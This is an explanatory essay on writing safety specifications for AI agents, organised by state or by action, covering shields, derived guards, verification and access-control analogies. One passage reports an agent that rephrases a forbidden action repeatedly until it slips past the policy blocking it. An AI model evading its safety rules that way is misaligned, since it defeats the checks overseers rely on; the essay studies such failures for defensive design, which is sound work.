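# State-based and action-based specification of safe behaviour for AI agents

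## Agents, states, actions and safety specifications

An AI agent is a computer program that chooses actions and carries them out, such as steering a car or deleting a file. A safety specification states what the agent may and may not do, precisely enough to be checked. Nearly every useful specification has to mention circumstances, because the same action can be harmless in one situation and disastrous in another. Designers can organise a specification by state or by action. A state-based specification gives, for each situation, the set of actions that are safe in it. An action-based specification gives, for each action, the set of situations in which it is safe. Mandel, Best and colleagues (2019) present the two as "natural alternatives" in *Let's Keep It Safe* and do not claim to have invented either. They prefer the action-based form where an agent has many actions or keeps gaining new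 ones.

Do state-based and action-based specifications differ in what they can permit and forbid, or only in how hard they are to write, check and extend? And does attaching a rule to each action suit an agent that gains new actions?

### States, actions, transitions and policies

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. Its standard model, the Markov decision process, has a set of states, a set of actions, a description of how actions change states, and a reward. The reward can mostly be ignored for questions of safety.

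A state describes everything about the agent's situation at one moment that the specification can refer to. If the description leaves out whether a file has a backup, no rule can depend on backups. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that designers often add dimensions to the state that are needed for safety but not for ordinary control.

An action is one thing the agent can choose to do in a state, such as a movement or a call to a software tool. Doing nothing usually counts as an action too, which matters for defaults.

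A transition model describes which states can follow when the agent takes an action in a state. In a Markov decision process, it is a function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. People who want guarantees often use a coarser model, a set large enough to include every state that might follow, given what they do not know about the world.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A thermostat's policy would fit on an index card, but the policy of an agent built on a large language model is encoded in billions of numbers, and nobody can work it out by reading them.

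### An agent that handles files

Suppose, for example, that an agent tidies a company's shared drive, one file at a time. Three yes/no facts about the file define the state: whether it has a backup, whether someone else is using it, and whether it is confidential. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. The agent has three possible actions: it can read the file, delete it or send it outside the company. There are therefore 8 × 3 = 24 state-action pairs. A safe pair is one where taking that action in that state is safe.

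Suppose the company judges that reading a file is always safe, that deleting it is safe if it has a backup and nobody else is using it, and that sending it is safe if it is not confidential. Leaving the file alone is always possible and, for now, always safe, so we leave it off the list of actions.

Whether deleting is safe depends on the state: it is safe in two of the eight states and unsafe in the other six. A designer who wants one rule for deletion in every state can ban it, but then the drive fills up with files that the agent could have removed at no risk. If she permits it instead, she has to accept the six unsafe cases.

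Knowing part of the state may not be enough to tell whether an action is safe. If the agent has confirmed the backup but does not know whether a colleague has the file open, deleting it could be safe or unsafe. *SafeCommit* (2026) describes a controller for such cases. It stands between the agent and the outside world and keeps a set of the possible situations ("worlds") that the evidence has not ruled out. It releases an action only if the action is safe in every world in the set. Otherwise it looks for a probe with few side effects, in this case checking who has the file open, and then repeats the test.

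Two states in which exactly the same actions are safe can be merged without changing which actions the controller releases. This reduces the eight file states to four, distinguished only by whether deleting is safe and whether sending is safe. An agent that only has to delete the file does not need to know whether it is confidential.

### What counts as safe, whether the agent complies, and who checks

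*Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, 2024) defines a safety specification as "a formally evaluable definition of safety". Whether the agent's behaviour meets the specification, and who determines this, are separate questions.

The three matters are easy to confuse because a failure in any of them can look the same from outside. Suppose an agent deletes a spreadsheet that a colleague has open, and she loses an afternoon's work. The designer may have forgotten to write that files in use are off limits. In that case the agent complied with a faulty specification, and rewriting the rules would fix the problem. Rewriting them would not help if the rule was already there and either the agent broke it or a program that checks the agent's actions before they reach the drive relied on an hour-old record of who had which file open.

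*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a research programme that separates three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world outside it; a safety specification, which describes what effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces an auditable proof that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee therefore depends on how accurate the world model is. For example, on a real shared drive, a proof is worth little if its world model assumes that nobody opens a file between the check and the deletion.

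What counts as safe is ultimately a human judgement, and Dalrymple and colleagues think that society should ideally settle its criteria for acceptable risk by collective deliberation. Mandel and colleagues assume a function C(s, a) that is true exactly when action a is safe in state s. The agent does not know C. People can supply only an approximation, Ĉ(s, a), and an agent that follows Ĉ exactly will still do harm wherever Ĉ is true and C is false. Mandel and colleagues therefore judge a specification first by its precision, the share of state-action pairs marked safe that really are safe. Because a specification can achieve high precision by marking almost nothing as safe, they use the number of pairs marked safe as a secondary measure.

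Whether an agent complies with a specification depends on its policy. For a small deterministic agent, one can check by looking up what the policy does in each of the eight file states and comparing that with the specification. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) accepts this method for deterministic agents but denies that it works for agents built on generative models, whose output can change sharply after a small change in input. The paper also describes an agent that correctly rejects a forbidden action, then rephrases essentially the same action several times until it gets past the policy forbidding it.

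Krasowski distinguishes between offline and online verification. Offline verification checks the finished policy in every admissible state. For a self-driving car, this requires working out every traffic situation that could occur, which is usually infeasible, and the check must be repeated whenever the policy is updated. Online verification computes, at each step, which actions are safe in the agent's current state. It doesn't need a list of all states in advance, but it does need a model of the system and must run fast enough to keep up with the agent.

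Verification may not identify every safe action. Krasowski and colleagues use a function φ(s, a) that equals 1 if a verification procedure has shown action a to be safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. A value of 0 can therefore mean that the action is unsafe or that its safety has not been proven. The actions that pass are a subset of the safe ones, possibly a much smaller one.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out a security principle that is relevant to online checks. The principle, "complete mediation", requires a system to check every access to every object. They were suspicious of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because authority can change after the check. The file agent has the same problem with changes of state, since a colleague can open a file a second after the agent has confirmed that nobody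 was using it.

### Rules on single steps and rules on histories

All the rules so far apply to one step at a time. Applying the rule "Do not send a confidential file outside", for example, requires knowing the current state and the proposed action, but not what happened earlier.

Now suppose the agent reads a confidential salary list, then opens a public price list and sends it to a customer. Reading is always safe and the price list is not confidential, so both steps pass. But the message could also contain the salaries. To prevent this, the company needs a rule on the agent's history, such as "after reading a confidential file, send nothing outside". Bellay and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which an autonomous vehicle violates a ban on targeting civilians by carrying out "look" and "shoot" as separate actions.

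Schneider gave the standard treatment of such rules in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), which defines a security policy as a condition on sets of executions, where an execution is a whole sequence of steps. Ordinary access control is a special case that excludes sequences ending with an unacceptable operation. His main example of a rule that depends on earlier steps is "No Send after FileRead". He enforces it with a small automaton that has two states of its own, "no file read" and "file read". The automaton starts in "no file read", moves to "file read" when the program reads a file, and from then on accepts no send.

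Putting the automaton's memory into the state turns the history rule back into a rule on single steps. If the file agent's state includes a fourth yes/no fact, whether the agent has already read a confidential file, there are 16 states and the rule becomes "sending is unsafe whenever the fourth fact is true". *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the same construction to learning agents. In one example, set in a game-like world, dealing with a dangerous creature becomes safe only after the agent has collected wood and iron and visited a smith's table. An automaton tracks that progress, and its current state becomes an extra dimension of the agent's state.

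Specifications that pair states with actions can express more than they first seem to, but each additional yes/no fact recorded in the state doubles the number of states.

This trick has limits. Schneider shows that a ban on information flow, strictly understood, is not a condition on single executions. Whether one variable reveals another depends on what would have happened in other possible runs, which a record of the actual run does not contain. A monitor can therefore only enforce a stricter rule, such as "No Send after FileRead", which also blocks many messages that would have leaked nothing. A monitor also cannot enforce a guarantee that nobody waits forever for a resource, because at any finite moment the wait might still end. If the guarantee instead sets a maximum wait in seconds, a monitor can detect a violation.

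### What happens to pairs nobody mentioned

Designers rarely consider every state-action pair. They list some pairs and leave the rest to a default, which either allows or forbids every unlisted pair. The default is part of the specification, because two designers who write identical lists but choose different defaults can end up with opposite rules for most of what the agent might do.

Suppose actions are allowed by default, and the designer of the file agent prohibits deleting files that have no backup and sending confidential files, but forgets about files in use. The specification then allows two unsafe state-action pairs, because the agent can delete a backed-up file that someone is using, whether or not the file is confidential. Normal operation doesn't reveal the gap until a colleague loses work.

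If the default is "forbidden", she writes permissions instead. Suppose she permits deletion only for files that have a backup, are not in use and are not confidential. The last condition is unnecessary, so the agent refuses to delete confidential files that are backed up and not in use, even though deleting them would be safe. Somebody will notice the first time it refuses to delete an old confidential file.

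This asymmetry is the classic argument for forbidding by default, a principle Saltzer and Schroeder credit to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser. They observed that a mistake in a permission-based mechanism tends to cause a refusal, which people detect quickly, while a mistake in an exclusion-based mechanism tends to allow something it should have blocked, which may go unnoticed. They added that in a large system some objects will always get too little thought.

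The argument is a good one, but refusing actions can greatly reduce how well a system performs. Mandel and colleagues worked with an educational game in which experts had written new hints, each for one specific situation where a pupil was stuck. In a first trial, each hint appeared only in the exact state for which it was written, one of roughly 540. The results were poor, and the paper suggests, without having measured the cause, that the system was probably too constrained. Krasowski reports something similar for driving. A car standing still at a junction is easy to verify as safe, but a safety check for crossing intersections that ignored right of way significantly reduced how often the automated car reached its goal.

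A more basic objection is that refusing may itself be dangerous. Massacci, in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security*, argues that the 1975 principle rests on a tacit assumption that the system's purpose is to give people information. If such a system denies a request, the user keeps the access she already had and nothing gets worse. This doesn't necessarily hold for machines that control physical things. His starkest example is the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019. By his account, the pilots tried to take control from the anti-stall software, but the software refused them and put the aircraft into a dive because of faulty sensor readings.

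The file agent avoided this problem only because its description stipulated that leaving a file alone is always safe. That stipulation would be false if the shared drive held a document full of working passwords that everyone could read, because each hour the agent refused to delete it would do damage. It therefore helps to count doing nothing as an action. Krasowski and colleagues require inaction to pass the safety function φ like any other action, and they count a state as provably safe only if at least one action in it passes. When their agent proposes an action that fails the check, one remedy they describe is to substitute a verified action from a failsafe controller. Forbidding by default then requires the designer to have found a safe action for every state the agent can reach.

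## Listing safe actions by state and safe states by action

S is the set of all states, A is the set of all actions, and S × A is the set of all state-action pairs. A single-step specification that classifies every pair as safe or unsafe defines a subset R of S × A, the set of safe pairs. R is unordered, so a designer writing it down has to group the pairs by state or by action.

Grouping by state gives the state-based form, with one set A(s) for each state s (∈ means "is a member of"):

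A(s) = {a : (s, a) ∈ R}

Grouping by action gives the action-based form, with one set S(a) for each action a:

S(a) = {s : (s, a) ∈ R}

Each grouping determines the other. By definition, a is in A(s) exactly when (s, a) is in R, which is also exactly when s is in S(a). We can therefore build S(a) from the sets A(s) alone by collecting every state s whose A(s) contains a, and build A(s) from the sets S(a) alone by collecting every action a whose S(a) contains s.

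Counting the possible specifications for the file agent, which has eight states and three actions, confirms this. Each state can have any of 2³ = 8 sets of safe actions, which gives 8⁸. Each action can have any of 2⁸ = 256 sets of safe states, which gives 256³. Both numbers equal 2²⁴, or 16,777,216.

Control engineers routinely switch between the two groupings. In supervisory control theory, a "supervisor" is a program that follows a machine's state and disables some of the events that could happen next. Cai and Wonham (2013), in *Supervisor Localization of Discrete-Event Systems based on State Tree Structures*, define a supervisor as a function f that assigns to each state the set of events it leaves enabled. For each event σ, they also define a function f_σ that equals 1 in the states where f enables σ and 0 elsewhere, and they note that these functions together represent f completely.

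The proof assumes that the specification covers every state-action pair. If some pairs are missing, the resulting errors depend on whether the designer lists safe states for each action or safe actions for each state. If missing pairs are forbidden by default, a designer who lists by action and forgets sending forbids it in all eight states, including the four where it is safe. When listing by state, forgetting one state forbids every action there, even reading.

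### The file agent in both forms

Here is the file agent's specification, state by state:

| Has a backup | In use | Confidential | Safe actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | read, delete, send |
| yes | no | yes | read, delete |
| yes | yes | no | read, send |
| yes | yes | yes | read |
| no | no | no | read, send |
| no | no | yes | read |
| no | yes | no | read, send |
| no | yes | yes | read |

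Of the 24 pairs, 14 are safe: eight for reading, two for deleting and four for sending. Action by action, three guards cover the same 14 pairs:

- Read: always.
- Delete: the file has a backup and nobody is using it.
- Send: the file is not confidential.

The list by action takes three lines instead of eight because each guard describes its states by a condition. Grouping by action does not save space by itself. If the designer listed the safe states for each action one at a time, she would write 8 + 2 + 4 = 14 entries, as many as in the table.

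A designer who works by state can use conditions too. She could write "if the file is confidential, do not send it; if it has no backup, do not delete it; if somebody is using it, do not delete it". *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues, 2020) reports that a Dutch standard for waterway locks contains 16 safety requirements in this form, each of which describes a state of the lock and disables certain actions in that state. Engineers can rewrite these requirements as guards of the form "σ needs C", where σ is an event and C is a condition on the state. Confusingly, the paper calls these guards "state-based expressions", because the condition mentions states. For the file agent, the rewriting merges the two prohibitions on deletion into one guard, "deleting a file needs it to have a backup and not be in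 use".

Conditions matter far more in larger systems. Goorden and colleagues study a training production line with 28 actuators, such as motors and pneumatic cylinders, and 59 sensors. If each of these 87 parts had only two positions, the line would have 2⁸⁷ combined states, more than 10²⁶, which is too many to list in a table. With two actions per actuator, 56 guards would be enough, one for each action. Conditions also help when a computer designs the supervisor. Cai and Wonham store them as binary decision diagrams, which represent yes/no functions compactly, so the work of computing a supervisor grows with the size of the diagrams instead of the number of states.

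No notation makes every specification short, though. The file agent has 2²⁴ possible specifications, so some of them take 24 yes/no answers to identify, however the designer groups the pairs. The guards are short because deletion and sending each depend on only one or two facts.

### Where grouping by state is shorter

A warehouse robot might have an emergency button and twenty actions, one of which is stopping. While somebody is holding the button down, only stopping is safe. Otherwise, every action is safe. Grouped by state, the specification has two lines: "button down: stop" and "button up: any action". Grouped by action, it has twenty lines, because stopping is always safe and each of the other nineteen actions needs its own guard, "button up".

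The action-based form also leaves more room for error. If the nineteen actions already have their own guards about loads, speeds and people nearby, the designer has to add the emergency clause to each one. If she misses one, the robot could still swing its arm, for example, during an emergency. In the state-based form, the emergency has a single row that she can check at a glance.

She could shorten the action-based version by writing "every action except stopping needs the button up". This phrase covers a whole group of actions, just as a condition covers a whole group of states. So which form is shorter depends largely on which groups the designer's language can describe. Guards work well when a few facts separate the safe states from the unsafe ones. Lists by state suit situations that rule out most actions at once, especially if the designer has names for kinds of action, such as "anything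 that moves".

### Social laws

*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) formally defines an action-based specification. Shoham and Tennenholtz were thinking of buildings full of mobile robots, each with its own programmer, and wanted rules that would keep the robots out of each other's way without a central controller or constant negotiation.

In work on social laws, a constraint is a pair (a, φ), where a is an action and φ is a sentence that is true in some states and false in others. The constraint prohibits a wherever φ is true. A social law is a set of constraints with at most one for each action. This limit doesn't reduce what a law can prohibit, because a designer can join two prohibitions with "or". As a social law, the file agent's specification has two constraints: (delete, the file has no backup or somebody is using it) and (send, the file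 is confidential). Reading has no constraint, so the law permits it in every state. Actions are therefore allowed by default, and φ is the negation of the guard.

Even if a law is written action by action, an agent has to pick one action in its current state, so it needs to know which actions are open to it there. Shoham and Tennenholtz define a legal plan as a policy, DO, that never chooses an action in a state where the law prohibits it. In the notation above, DO(s) must be in A(s), so a legal plan exists only if A(s) is non-empty for every s. Shoham and Tennenholtz point out that some laws prohibit even doing nothing in certain states. One of their traffic laws forbids robots to stop unless the robot in front has stopped or the law itself requires a stop.

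Shoham and Tennenholtz define laws by action but write their example laws mostly by place. In their simplest example, robots that cannot sense one another all follow a single snaking loop around a square grid. A robot must move left on even rows and right on odd rows, with special instructions near the edges. This is a state-based specification in which every A(s) has exactly one member. Written as constraints, the same law would have to prohibit moving up, moving down, moving right and standing still on every square where the robot must move left. Requiring one action means prohibiting all the others, so laws that mostly state what an agent must do are easier to write by state.

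The snaking law prevents all collisions, but a robot may have to travel through the whole grid to reach a neighbouring square. A good law should also let agents reach their goals efficiently, but even finding a law that guarantees they can reach them at all is computationally hard in general.

### Reviewing, looking up and writing the rules

A reviewer who wants to know when the file agent could delete something can read one line of the guards instead of scanning all eight rows of the table for the word "delete". If she wants to know what the agent could do to a confidential file that somebody is using, she can read two rows of the table instead of working through every guard.

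Some faults show up only when the reviewer considers several guards together. In *Automated Verification of Social Law Robustness in STRIPS*, Karpas, Shleyfman and Tennenholtz represent social laws as changes to the preconditions of actions, and let an agent wait until a precondition becomes true. They describe a junction where each car has to wait until there is no car to its right. This guard is reasonable for any one car, but if four cars arrive from four directions, each has another on its right and all wait forever. A state-based table that covered all four cars would have a row for this situation, showing that no car may enter. To find such faults, Karpas and colleagues use a planning program to search for plans that work for each agent alone but together end in a failed action or a deadlock.

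For some machines, a simpler check is enough. Goorden and colleagues draw a graph with a node for each component and an arrow from component X to component Y whenever a guard on X's actions refers to Y's state. They prove that if the graph has no cycles and the model meets some further conditions, including that each action has at most one guard, the guards as written never leave the machine stuck. The proof starts with components that depend on nothing else, typically sensors, which can reach any of their positions whatever the rest of the machine does. Guards that refer only to these components can therefore always become true eventually, so the components they govern can move freely too, and so on up the graph. A cycle doesn't necessarily mean that the machine can get stuck. Goorden and colleagues give two small systems with the same cyclic graph, only one of which can get stuck.

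Reviewing guards one at a time also assumes that changing one guard does not affect whether another is correct. This assumption can fail when several agents share the same rules. In Shoham and Tennenholtz's model, the possible results of an action depend on the law in force. Turning left at the same junction may be safe under one set of traffic rules and risk a collision under another. If the designer relaxes the rule on entering junctions, she has to recheck the rule on turning left.

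At run time, the better form depends on whether the agent is checking one action or needs a list of safe actions to choose from. To check a proposed action, it evaluates that action's guard, which may require only part of the state (for deletion, everything except confidentiality). With the table, it has to find the right row, or else check that "delete" appears in both rows that fit what it knows. Cai and Wonham make use of this saving when they divide a central supervisor among the parts of a machine. Each part tracks only which group of states the system is in, and the groups are just fine enough to decide that part's own events. For a list of safe actions, the agent is better off with the table, where it reads one row. With guards, it has to evaluate one for every action it has, though this takes little time if there are only three.

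The two forms also require different knowledge. Someone who lists safe actions by state must know everything the agent can do in each state. Someone who lists safe states by action can consider one action at a time, but has to think of every circumstance that bears on it, including some that seem unrelated. Safety engineers often start from states, because they analyse failures by looking for situations in which some action would be dangerous, and the Dutch lock requirements are organised this way. Programmers of machines tend to think about one motor or valve at a time. Both forms also need conditions that the agent can observe. Karpas and colleagues note that it makes sense for a robot to wait for a condition only if it can sense whether the condition holds. For example, "Nobody is using the file" is a useful guard only if the shared drive reports open files.

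### The same table in computer access control

Computer security has a well-known version of the same choice. Lampson's *Protection* (1971) describes an access matrix, a table with a row for each "domain" and a column for each protected object, such as a file. A domain is a context in which a program has certain powers, such as one user's account. Each cell lists the kinds of access the domain has to the object, such as "read" or "write".

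Most cells are empty, so storing the whole table would be wasteful. Lampson describes two alternatives. The system can attach to each domain a list of the objects it can use, whose entries are called capabilities, or attach to each object a list of who can use it, called an access control list. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) gives an example with three users and three files. Alice can read the password file and write to a file called foo. Bob can read the password file and the message of the day. Carol can do all three. This makes seven permissions, whether they are listed by user (two, two and three) or by file (three, two and two).

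Miller and colleagues nevertheless call it a myth that access control lists and capabilities are equivalent. They accept that both can represent the same table at a given moment, but object that a security system also needs rules for changing the table, and that these rules differ between systems built on the two kinds of list. They think most people overlook these rules and remember only the table. Lampson himself had proposed some rules that let a domain that owns a file give others access to it, but he left open whether the owner should be able to take that access away.

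They identify three differences that follow from switching between columns and rows:

- **Naming.** An access control list sits with the file and points to users, so a user needs some separate way to name the file, such as a path. A capability points from the user to the file, so it can name the file and grant access at once.
- **New users.** Whoever maintains an access control list has to know which users exist. This is difficult if they come and go all the time, so in practice these systems control access for whole user accounts. Capability systems can give every running program its own permissions.
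- **Editing.** With access control lists, the power to change permissions normally comes file by file. With capabilities, each user or program manages its own list.

The difference in naming has practical consequences. In a standard example, a compiler has permission to write to a billing file. A user asks it to write debugging output and gives the billing file's name as the destination. The compiler overwrites the bills because it uses its own permission to write to the file the user named. If the user had been required to supply a capability along with the name, she could not have named a file she had no right to change.

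Only the difference in naming follows from logic alone. Miller and colleagues say that no access control list can combine naming with permission. They concede that the differences in creating users and editing permissions, which they observe in actual systems, are not necessary consequences of the table. They also say that storing permissions by row makes it possible to combine naming with permission but does not guarantee it. The systems they favour, in which a capability is a reference to a software object, add rules about how programs pass capabilities on.

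*Capability Myths Demolished* was criticised in a mailing-list thread of the same name. Gutmann (2015) complains that one can "demolish" all sorts of myths with carefully picked examples and solutions that need not work in practice. Frantz (2015), replying, quotes Jerry Leichter's view that the paper "cheats a bit" by answering complaints about capabilities with extensions to the model. These are fair objections to the claim that capability systems are better, but they don't affect the simpler point that two systems can have the same table now and different rules for changing it.

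The equivalence proof still holds after any change to R, the set of safe state-action pairs, because the new set can also be listed as safe actions by state or safe states by action. But the people who maintain a specification also have a procedure for changing it, and R does not include that procedure.

The argument about naming is weak here because a state such as "backed up, not in use, confidential" cannot hold a permission, use it or pass it to Bob, as Alice can. Only the file agent acts, and its states are circumstances it encounters. An agent that acts on other people's requests could still make the compiler's mistake, but grouping safe pairs by state would not prevent it.

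The choice between the two listings affects who in an organisation edits the rules. If a company keeps one guard per action, listing the states in which that action is safe, it can put the team that runs the deletion tool in charge of the deletion guard. If it groups the rules by state, the legal department can own all the rules about confidential files. Both arrangements can work, but they differ in who could introduce a mistake.

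The difficulty of keeping up with new users has the closest counterpart here. A list by state includes actions and a guard refers to facts about states, so either can go out of date when those actions or facts change. Suppose the company begins to place some files under legal hold, which means nobody may delete them. The state now has a fourth yes/no fact, so the table grows from eight rows to sixteen and is incomplete until the designer fills in the eight new rows. The three guards remain readable, but the deletion guard is now wrong, because it permits the agent to delete a file under legal hold if the file has a backup and nobody is using it. If the agent gains an action instead, the designer who groups by state has the extra work, which is to decide for each state whether the new action is safe.

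## Forbidden states and the action rules they imply

A designer who lists the safe actions for each state, or the safe states for each action, has to judge the actions herself. She could instead specify which states must never occur and calculate which actions could lead to them. She can write a state constraint such as "the cart must never be past the wall" without knowing anything about motors or brakes. That information comes from a transition model, which is used to calculate a derived guard for each action.

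*Safe and Robust Robot Behavior Planning via Constraint Programming* (Vermaelen and Holvoet, 2023) gives an example in which one state constraint replaces several action rules. A robot carries workpieces around a demonstration factory on a conveyor belt mounted on its back. The belt must be off whenever the robot is in the corridor or at its charger, because otherwise it could drop things near people. In the original version of the paper's planning program, Tumato, an engineer had to enforce this with rules on actions. The robot must not receive or deliver a workpiece in the corridor or at the charger. While the belt is running, it must not set off for any destination if the trip could end in either place, which takes one rule per destination. The extended version accepts the single state constraint "in the corridor or at the charger, the belt is off" and works out which actions would violate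 it.

Let K be the set of acceptable states, and let N(s, a) be the set of states that might follow when the agent takes action a in state s. A one-step rule allows a in s if N(s, a) ⊆ K, meaning that every state that might follow is acceptable.

Vermaelen and Holvoet give each action one intended effect and, where needed, a list of foreseeable mishaps. For example, a robot that tries to receive a workpiece may end up with the piece stuck and the belt running. The planner uses only intended effects to reach a goal, but also checks the mishaps when it tests for safety. It also rules out stopping the belt and driving off at the same time, because the robot might drive off before the belt stops.

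### A cart that cannot stop in time

The one-step rule is enough for an agent that can always stop where it is. It fails for anything with momentum.

Suppose a cart is at distance d from a wall and moves towards it at speed v. At each step, the cart brakes (lowering v by one), keeps its speed, or accelerates (raising v by one), and then moves by its new speed. The only constraint is d ≥ 0. When d = 4 and v = 3, the one-step rule lets the cart accelerate, because it then moves four units to d = 0, which the constraint permits. But its speed is now 4, so even if it brakes at the next step, it moves three more units, to d = −3.

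The state "at the wall with speed 4" satisfies the constraint, but every continuation violates it. Tumato produces no plan when there are such states. Vermaelen and Holvoet describe a robot that doesn't always move as intended on a five-by-five grid whose outer cells are forbidden. Some of the inner cells have no safe action, so the planner finds no complete policy until the designer adds assumptions that exclude those cells. The designer learns of the problem before the robot runs, but has to fix it by hand.

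### Removing states until nothing changes

A simple procedure finds the states from which the agent can stay safe for ever:

1. Start with K, the set of states that satisfy the constraint.
2. Remove every state in which each available action could lead outside the current set.
3. Repeat step 2 on the smaller set until a round removes nothing.

If the number of states is finite, the procedure must stop, because every round except the last removes at least one state. The remaining states form a set K\*. The derived guard then applies the one-step rule to this smaller set, allowing action a in each state s of K\* for which N(s, a) ⊆ K\*.

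The procedure removes exactly those states from which unlucky outcomes can lead to a violation whatever the agent does. Each remaining state has at least one action whose possible results are all remaining states, so the agent can always take another safe step.

For the cart at speed 3, the first round removes distances 0 and 1, because even braking moves the cart two units. The second round removes distance 2, because braking from there takes the cart to the wall at speed 2, a state the first round removed. Distance 3 remains, since the cart can brake three times, moving two units, then one, then none.

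In general, a cart that brakes all the way from speed v travels (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 units. K\* therefore contains the states with d ≥ v(v − 1)/2. To find the guard for accelerating, note that the action leaves the cart at distance d − (v + 1) with speed v + 1. That state is in K\* if d − (v + 1) ≥ (v + 1)v/2, which gives d ≥ (v + 1)(v + 2)/2. The same calculation for the other two actions gives:

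| Action | Derived guard | At v = 3 | One-step rule at v = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake (v ≥ 1) | d ≥ v(v − 1)/2 | d ≥ 3 | d ≥ 2 |
| Keep speed | d ≥ v(v + 1)/2 | d ≥ 6 | d ≥ 3 |
| Accelerate | d ≥ (v + 1)(v + 2)/2 | d ≥ 10 | d ≥ 4 |

All three guards depend on speed, although the constraint d ≥ 0 doesn't include it. If an engineer fits stronger brakes, the guards change and the constraint stays the same. A new action for the cart would get its guard from the same constraint.

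Derived guards don't help choose an action once the cart is outside K\*, because a set of safe pairs doesn't rank the unsafe ones. At d = 2 and v = 3, all three guards fail, even though the cart would hit the wall at speed 1 if it braked and at speed 4 if it accelerated. Tumato partly addresses this problem. If an outside force pushes the robot into a state that violates a constraint, the planner looks for actions that restore safety within one step and picks the lowest-cost or fastest one.

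The larger problem is the number of states. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) describes an efficient version of repeated removal that works backwards from the failures. Whenever the algorithm marks a state as unsafe, it finds every state-action pair that could lead there and marks that pair as bad. Once all the actions in a state are bad, it marks the state as unsafe too. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of transitions, but on the paper's test problems it ran out of memory while still listing the failure states. Cai and Wonham had avoided such lists by using binary decision diagrams, but on these problems the diagrams also grew too large after a few steps.

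Schmalz and Jain do better by asking only whether one given state is safe. Their algorithm, iPI, starts from a preferred action in each state and follows the possible results. When every action in a state is unsafe, it marks that state and revises the plan, and it stops as soon as it has a plan that avoids failure. It settled almost all of the test cases within a second, including some with up to 80 whole-number variables. However, an answer about one state doesn't provide a guard, so the method suits a designer testing a finished policy better than one who wants readable rules.

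### Shields

An agent that learns by trial and error will try dangerous actions unless something stops it. To prevent this, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) brought derived guards into reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. They adapted an earlier idea of attaching a "shield" to a system to enforce safety while it runs. Before learning starts, a program computes the shield from a safety specification and a rough model of the environment. The shield stays in place during and after learning.

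A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A preemptive shield looks up A(s), the set of safe actions in the current state, and gives it to the agent to choose from. A post-posed shield evaluates the guard of the action the agent has chosen and replaces that action only if it is unsafe.

To compute the shield, Alshiekh and colleagues treat safety as a game between the agent and its environment. The agent wins if play never leaves the safe states. Its "winning region" is the set of states from which it can guarantee a win however the environment moves, which for a plain state constraint is K\*. In their example, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before it gets there. The specification can also use an automaton of the kind Schneider used to cover histories, such as "once a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds".

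The model must allow every sequence of events that the real environment can produce, but it needn't be exact otherwise and can leave out anything irrelevant to safety. For the cart's shield, the model must include the cart's speed and its distance from the wall, but not the wall's colour or the reward for reaching it.

A post-posed shield also has to choose a replacement for each unsafe action. For actions on a continuous scale, such as steering angles, a common choice is the nearest safe action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) studies how this choice affects learning. It counts an action as safe only if some policy could keep to the constraints for ever afterwards. Suppose the strongest safe acceleration is 1. If the agent asks for 2 or for 20, the shield substitutes 1 and the agent earns the same reward, so it doesn't learn that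 20 was further off. A common remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. Markgraf and colleagues find that the problem does more harm when the correction is part of the policy being trained than when it is part of the agent's environment, although with suitable remedies the first approach can match or beat the second.

### Deriving guards or writing them directly

In *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025) distinguish a "derived" safe action set, which follows from constraints on states, from a "specified" one, which somebody writes down directly. Specified sets take little computation to enforce, but derived sets may be intractable to construct, even when the set of safe states has a simple shape.

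Engineers often overestimate N(s, a) to be safe. A large overestimate may leave some safe states with no action that passes, but good approximations can avoid this. In three simulated control tasks, Walter and colleagues found that agents trained under such safeguards learned as fast and performed as well as unprotected agents, or better.

In *Safety through Permissibility*, Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024) argue for writing the unsafe actions down directly. A shield based on safe states has to predict the next state before the agent acts, so it needs an accurate model, which is often unavailable. A shield based on unsafe actions only has to look up the proposed action. They also think that people more naturally call actions unsafe, and that states are better described as "dangerous".

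They tested this on CartPole, a standard exercise in which an agent moves a cart to balance a pole. An attempt fails when the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart strays too far from the centre. When the pole was more than 3 degrees off vertical and still falling, their guards forbade pushing the cart in the direction opposite to the fall. The shielded agent learned to balance the pole in 200 attempts, while an unshielded agent had not learned to after 500. In a driving simulator, they forbade steering towards the edge of the road once the car was more than halfway there, and the agent learned in 40 attempts.

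These results support simple guards as an aid to learning, but they are weaker evidence about safety. Politowicz and colleagues say that their shields guarantee correctness "by definition", because the shield blocks every action on the designer's list, but the list may be wrong. They also admit that their shields guarantee safety for only a single step and, as with the cart, could let a vehicle turn too late to overcome its momentum.

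The objection about prediction is also weaker than it seems. The cart's derived guard for keeping speed, d ≥ v(v + 1)/2, needs no prediction at run time either, because all the prediction happens beforehand, when the guard is calculated. Somebody who writes a guard by hand has to do the same work in her head, and she might well write d ≥ v, which is the one-step rule and leads to a crash. Direct guards make sense when the chain of consequences is short and familiar, or when nobody has a usable model, although actions still have the same consequences without one.

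### Forbidding the agent to make a condition false

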